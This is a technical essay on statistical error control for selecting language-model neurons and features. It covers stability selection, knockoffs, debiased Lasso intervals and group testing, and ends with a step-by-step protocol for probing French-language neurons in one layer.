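Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned the idea of repeating a selection on new samples into a procedure with an error bound:

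1. Draw a random half of the texts.
2. Run a selection method on that half, such as the Lasso, and stop once q neurons have entered.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep every neuron that the method chose in at least a share t of the halves.

With d candidates and t above 1/2, the number V of irrelevant neurons on the final list satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \le\ \frac{q^2}{(2t-1)\,d}.$$

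For 16,384 neurons with q = 50 and t = 0.9, the bound is 0.19, so at most about one list in five contains a false neuron.

The proof pairs each half of the texts with the other half. If the method treats all irrelevant neurons alike and does no worse than random guessing, it chooses any given one with probability at most q/d, or 0.3%. The two halves share no texts, so the neuron is chosen in both with probability at most (q/d)². A neuron chosen in 90% of the halves must be chosen in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. The chance of this is at most (q/d)²/0.8, and summing over all the neurons gives the bound.

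The exchangeability assumption is that the selection method treats all irrelevant neurons alike, and correlation easily breaks it. In Zhao and Yu's example, the irrelevant neuron X₃ was a blend of two relevant neurons, and the Lasso selected it first. With enough texts, the Lasso selects X₃ on every half of the data, so X₃ passes any selection-frequency threshold.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) redefines an error as a selected feature that the method would rarely choose on a random half of the data, and it bounds the number of such errors. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that these bounds require neither exchangeability nor better-than-random selection. In the example, the figure of 0.19 applies to neurons that the method would choose on at most 0.3% of random halves. This guarantee holds when features are correlated, but X₃ no longer counts as an error, because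 the Lasso chooses it every time. The guarantee also requires independent observations, so the data should be split by document.

Near-copies cause the opposite problem because they split the selections between them. Suppose neuron A has a coefficient of 0.1σ, neuron B has a correlation of 0.99 with it, and the method keeps whichever of the two fits better. With 28,084 passages, B fits better in about 20% of random halves. A reaches the 90% threshold in 46% of datasets and B in under 1%, so the list contains neither in the remaining 53%. A Lasso that continues until 50 neurons have entered will often select both, which avoids the split but may put B on the list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention that one can instead count how often the method selects at least one member of a related set, which for A and B would be in practically every half.

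The bound is also unhelpful when many neurons matter. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises setting q high enough to include all the true features. For the earlier case of 3,000 weakly informative neurons, q must be at least 3,000, and the bound would allow 687 false selections.

To exclude neurons like X₃, Meinshausen and Bühlmann propose a randomised Lasso, which changes each neuron's penalty at random on every run. Suppose each penalty is either λ or 5λ with equal probability. With a large dataset and a small λ, the Lasso selects X₃ only if its penalty is less than two thirds of the sum of the true neurons' penalties, which happens 5 times in 8. X₃ therefore appears in about 63% of runs instead of all of them, and a 90% threshold removes it. They prove that this method can recover the true support without the irrepresentable condition, but the constants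 are impractical. For 8 true neurons, even with perpendicular columns, the theorem only guarantees finding coefficients above about 4,900λ.

The paper's experiments are more encouraging. In a dataset with 115 samples and 4,088 genes, the researchers made all but 6 genes irrelevant by shuffling their values across samples. A cross-validated Lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Stability selection with the randomised Lasso ranked all 6 unshuffled genes above every shuffled one. However, the shuffling also removed the correlation between relevant and irrelevant genes, and that correlation is the main difficulty with activations.

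### A search for neurons behind false citations

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used stability selection to look for neurons in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that predict errors in citations the model writes from memory. It covered errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (article identifiers). The candidates were all 1,769,472 MLP neurons in the model's 64 layers. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with an elastic net penalty, which combines l1 and l2 terms, to 20 random resamples, each half the size of the data. They kept the neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits and had positive coefficients. The number kept ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles.

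The paper describes Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound as "well below one" but doesn't report q, the average number of neurons selected per fit. At t = 0.6, the bound is below one only if q is less than about 595. If q were 2,000, the bound would be 11. The paper also describes its features as highly correlated, which makes the bound's exchangeability assumption doubtful.

The researchers repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, and no neuron passed the threshold. This is good evidence that the selected neurons aren't just fitting noise. But shuffling the labels leaves no relevant neurons for an irrelevant one to correlate with, so the test can't detect a neuron like X₃.

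The researchers then intervened on the selected neurons. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by 4 cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, and zeroing them raised it to 82.8%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered title accuracy to 59.9%. The large drop shows that the title neurons, as a group, can affect titles, but the gain of 6.5 percentage points could easily be chance because each condition used only about 100 citations. The neurons also look less specific than their names suggest. Amplifying the title neurons cut author accuracy to zero, and zeroing them improved year accuracy more than zeroing the year neurons did.

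Other work measures repeatability but gives no error bound. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) ran an l1 selector 15 times for each setting and measured the overlap between the lists of selected neurons. At its chosen penalty, overlap rose steadily with the number of examples, up to 7,500. Some settings with few examples had perfect overlap only because every list was empty. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) resamples the data to test neurons associated with a language, and replaces any whose sign is unstable with the next-best candidate. This keeps the list at a fixed length even if fewer neurons belong on it.

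### Model-X knockoffs

The false discovery rate is the expected share of selected features that are not in the true support. Knockoffs control it by giving every real neuron a synthetic competitor that cannot matter. The model-X version, from Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, works as follows:

1. For each neuron, generate a synthetic copy without looking at the labels. The copies must be realistic enough that swapping any set of neurons with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
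2. Fit a model to all the neurons and copies together, and let W_j be the absolute coefficient of neuron j minus that of its copy.
3. For a target rate α, find the smallest threshold τ > 0 at which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\ \le\ \alpha,$$

and select the neurons with W_j ≥ τ.

An irrelevant neuron is as likely to score above its copy as below it, so the number of neurons that score at least τ below their copies estimates the number of irrelevant neurons that score at least τ above theirs. If 40 neurons score at least τ above their copies and 3 score at least τ below, the estimated share of false selections is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The guarantee holds in finite samples and for any relationship between activations and labels, so it doesn't need a sparse linear model, Gaussian noise or an irrepresentable condition.

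Because of the extra 1 in the numerator, the procedure must select either at least 10 neurons or none when the target is 10%. It can report exactly 8 French neurons only if the target is at least 12.5%.

Here a neuron is irrelevant if it adds no information about the label once all the other neurons are known. If neuron A carries the only signal and neuron B is a near-copy of A, this definition sensibly counts A as relevant and B as irrelevant. But if B is an exact copy, neither adds information once the other is known, so both count as irrelevant.

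The guarantee still holds when activations are correlated, but the procedure may find very little. A's copy must have the same correlation with B as A does, so when that correlation is high, the copy can't differ much from A. The simplest Gaussian construction gives every neuron the same correlation with its copy. A single pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.99 raises that value to at least 0.98 for the whole layer, even for neurons unrelated to the pair. Candès and colleagues note that this construction has very low power when there are many candidates, and they propose others that set the correlation separately for each neuron.

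Copies can fail even when they are uncorrelated with their originals. Suppose every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.5. One can then construct copies with zero correlation to their originals, but the sum of a neuron and its copy is the same for every neuron, so X₁ − X₂ equals the second copy minus the first. If the label depends on X₁ − X₂, the copies explain it exactly as well as the real neurons. Spector and Janson (2020), in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability*, proved that the usual constructions can be powerless in such cases. They instead construct copies so that each neuron is hard to reconstruct from the other neurons and the copies, which was often much more powerful in simulations with correlated features.

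### What a wrong distribution costs

Making the copies requires knowing the distribution of the activations, which a researcher can estimate by running the model on millions of unlabelled texts. But these texts need the same mix as the probing dataset. If half of the labelled passages are French, copies based on ordinary English web text will have the wrong correlations.

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out the cost of errors. Let D_j be the evidence that someone who knew the true distribution would have about which column is the real neuron and which is the copy, as a log-likelihood ratio summed over all the texts. A perfect copy gives D_j = 0. For irrelevant neurons j, they prove that

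$$\mathrm{FDR}\ \le\ \min_{\varepsilon\ge0}\left\{\alpha e^{\varepsilon}+P\left(\max_j D_j>\varepsilon\right)\right\}.$$

If no D_j exceeds 0.5, a target error rate of 10% gives a bound of 16.5%. But D_j adds up over texts, so to stay within 0.5 over 28,084 passages, each passage can add no more than 0.000018 on average. More labelled data therefore requires a more accurate distribution. Actual error rates may be much lower than this worst-case bound. The bound assumes that the researcher estimated the distribution from data other than the texts under analysis.

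Matching only the means and correlations may not be enough to control false discoveries. Barber and colleagues point to examples where it fails because the true distribution has heavy tails. SAE features are an extreme case, because a feature that is exactly zero on 99% of texts is easy to distinguish from a Gaussian copy, which is almost never exactly zero. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the true and estimated distributions allow the same values. *ARK* (2023) describes a result that allows an estimated covariance matrix, but the result is asymptotic and assumes jointly Gaussian features.

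This matters for *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), the only published use on SAE features that a search for this topic found, although there may be others. The paper studied the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences using Pythia-70M. It kept the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features and selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. However, it used Gaussian copies and estimated their covariance from the same sentences, so the theorem doesn't establish that the false discovery rate was at most 10%.

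Knockoffs limit false selections but not missed features, and low power would leave out many relevant ones. Enkhbayar's further conclusion that about 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal therefore doesn't follow. An irrelevant feature also scores lower than its knockoff copy about half the time, so a negative W_j doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the feature is misleading.

The original knockoffs, by Barber and Candès, work without knowing the distribution of the activations. But they require a linear model with Gaussian noise, and their exact guarantee needs at least twice as many examples as candidates, or 32,768 passages for this layer. They also lose power when neurons are nearly copies of each other.

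### Intervals for single coefficients

A researcher who wants to know whether one particular neuron matters could use the debiased Lasso, which corrects the shrinkage and gives each coefficient a confidence interval. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) writes the corrected estimate as

$$\hat\beta^{\,d}=\hat\beta+\frac1n MX^{\top}(Y-X\hat\beta),$$

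where β̂ is the Lasso estimate and M is an approximate inverse of the neurons' covariance matrix. The correction uses the signal that the Lasso leaves in the residual. In the earlier example with perpendicular columns, the Lasso gave coefficients of 2, 0.2 and 0, and the columns' inner products with the residual are 1, 1 and 0.4. Adding these gives 3, 1.2 and 0.4, the least-squares coefficients. With correlated neurons, M adjusts the correction so that it relies on the part of each neuron that the others don't predict.

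The 95% interval for neuron j is

$$\hat\beta^{\,d}_j\pm1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q_{jj}}{n}},\qquad Q=M\hat\Sigma M^{\top},$$

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026), a review and replication of the method, gives the coverage guarantee as a limit for large samples, so it is not exact for any given dataset.

The method requires a sparser true model than the Lasso does. According to *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2015), estimating the coefficients requires k well below n/log d, whereas valid intervals require k well below (√n)/log d. For 28,084 passages and 16,384 neurons, these limits are about 2,900 and 17. Eight true neurons is below 17, but not far below it. *De-biasing the Lasso* (2015) calls the stronger requirement "somewhat disappointing" and investigates whether it is necessary for Gaussian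 data.

*Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing* also assumes that the design matrix satisfies a compatibility condition, which is similar to a restricted eigenvalue condition. Other versions also require the inverse covariance matrix to be sparse, which *Inference in High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2021) describes as less natural than sparse coefficients. A sparse inverse covariance matrix would mean that each neuron depends directly on only a few others, which is as doubtful here as it was for preconditioning.

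When these conditions hold, near-copies widen the intervals, but the intervals remain valid. The table shows how the results for neuron A change as its correlation with B increases, given a coefficient of 0.1σ and 28,084 independent passages. The last column uses the stricter cutoff needed to test all 16,384 neurons with at most a 5% chance of any false positive. Without that correction, about 820 irrelevant neurons would have intervals that exclude zero.

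| Correlation of A and B | Half-width of A's 95% interval | Chance that it excludes zero | Chance after correcting for 16,384 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012σ | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.027σ | Near 100% | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.083σ | 66% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.26σ | 12% | Near 0% |

A wide interval is useful because, unlike a plain list of selected neurons, it shows the researcher that the data can't separate A from B.

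Candès and colleagues describe the conditional randomisation test as an alternative for single neurons. It repeatedly replaces one neuron's activations with random draws from their distribution given the other neurons' activations, and refits the model each time. The p-value is roughly the share of refits in which the fake neuron looks at least as important as the real one. Like knockoffs, the test requires the distribution of the activations but not a model of the labels. It is practical for one neuron, but testing every neuron with the same correction would take at least 330,000 refits per neuron.

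### Selecting and testing groups

If the data can't separate A from B, a researcher can still test whether the pair matters. In the table, the test of A alone has a signal of only 2.4 standard errors when the correlation is 0.99. A joint test doesn't have to separate A from B, so its signal is equivalent to about 17 standard errors at every correlation in the table.

To test whole clusters, researchers first group the neurons by correlation, using unlabelled text so that the labels can't influence the groups. They then test whether all the coefficients in a group are zero, for example by comparing the fit with and without the group. If the result is significant, they can test smaller groups within that group, stopping when the data can no longer separate them. Enkhbayar suggests a similar approach for SAE features as future work.

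The elastic net is one of two other methods that build grouping into the fit. It adds an l2 penalty to the Lasso. If A and B are exact copies, the l1 penalty is the same for coefficients of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The sum of squares is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the l2 penalty favours splitting the effect between A and B. With a correlation of 0.99 and an l2 weight of 0.1, the elastic net divides A's effect about 55 to 45 between A and B. This makes repeated selections more stable because both neurons tend to stay in the model. But the elastic net doesn't identify which neurons form a group, and B's large coefficient is not evidence that B matters separately.

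The group Lasso needs the groups in advance and charges for each one as a whole:

$$\lambda\sum_g\sqrt{|g|}\,\|\beta_g\|_2,$$

where |g| is the number of neurons in group g. It normally keeps all of a group's neurons or none of them, so it no longer has to choose between near-copies in the same group. Correlation between groups can still mislead it, in the same way that X₃ misleads the ordinary Lasso.

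A claim about a group is weaker than a claim about its members, because it means only that at least one neuron in the group carries information about the label that the neurons outside it lack. The claim becomes less informative as the group grows, and the group of all 16,384 neurons would pass almost any test.

Errors should also be counted by group. Suppose a list contains 9 true groups of 10 near-copies each, plus 9 unrelated false neurons. If every near-copy counts as correct, 9 of the 99 neurons are false, even though half of the 18 separate findings are. Candès and colleagues warn about the same mismatch in genetics, where researchers interpret a genetic variant as a sign of a whole region but count errors by variant.

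For dictionary features, a natural group may be a subspace. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier evidence that features which change with the random seed cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. A researcher could report the subspace without claiming that any one direction in it is special. Individual features still differ in quality, since stable features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have explanations that perfectly predicted where they fired.

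### A protocol for one probe

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that signal French in one layer of Pythia-6.9B, using the parliamentary passages. The numbers of groups and neurons below are invented.

1. **Split by document.** Put 60% of the documents in a selection set, 20% in a test set and 20% in an intervention set. Treat all translations of one debate as a single document, so that the same speech doesn't appear in two sets.
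2. **Measure correlations.** Run the model on separate unlabelled text with a similar mix of languages. Group neurons whose absolute correlation is at least 0.8, and fix the groups before looking at any labels. Suppose this leaves 12,000 groups, many with only one neuron.
3. **Select.** Draw 100 random halves of the selection documents. On each half, run the Lasso until it has chosen neurons from 50 groups.
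4. **Check repeatability.** Keep the groups with at least one chosen neuron in 90 or more of the halves. If irrelevant groups are exchangeable, the expected number of false groups is at most 50²/(0.8 × 12,000), or 0.26. If they aren't, the figure covers only groups that the method would rarely choose. Suppose 6 groups pass.
5. **Test the groups on new documents.** Fit a regression on the 6 groups in the test set, and test each group as a whole. Use standard errors that allow for dependence within documents, and divide the 5% significance level by 6. A group that passes adds information beyond the other five, though not necessarily beyond the rest of the layer.
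6. **Report the group.** List every member with its correlations and selection frequency, including members that the Lasso seldom chose. For example: "Neurons A, B and C have pairwise correlations above 0.9. At least one of them was selected in 97 of 100 half-samples, but none individually in more than 60."
7. **Intervene.** In the intervention set, replace the whole group's activations with their averages, then do the same for each member alone. Compare the loss on French and other text with the effect of random groups of the same size and similar activity. If only removing the whole group hurts French, claim an effect for the group and not for any single member.
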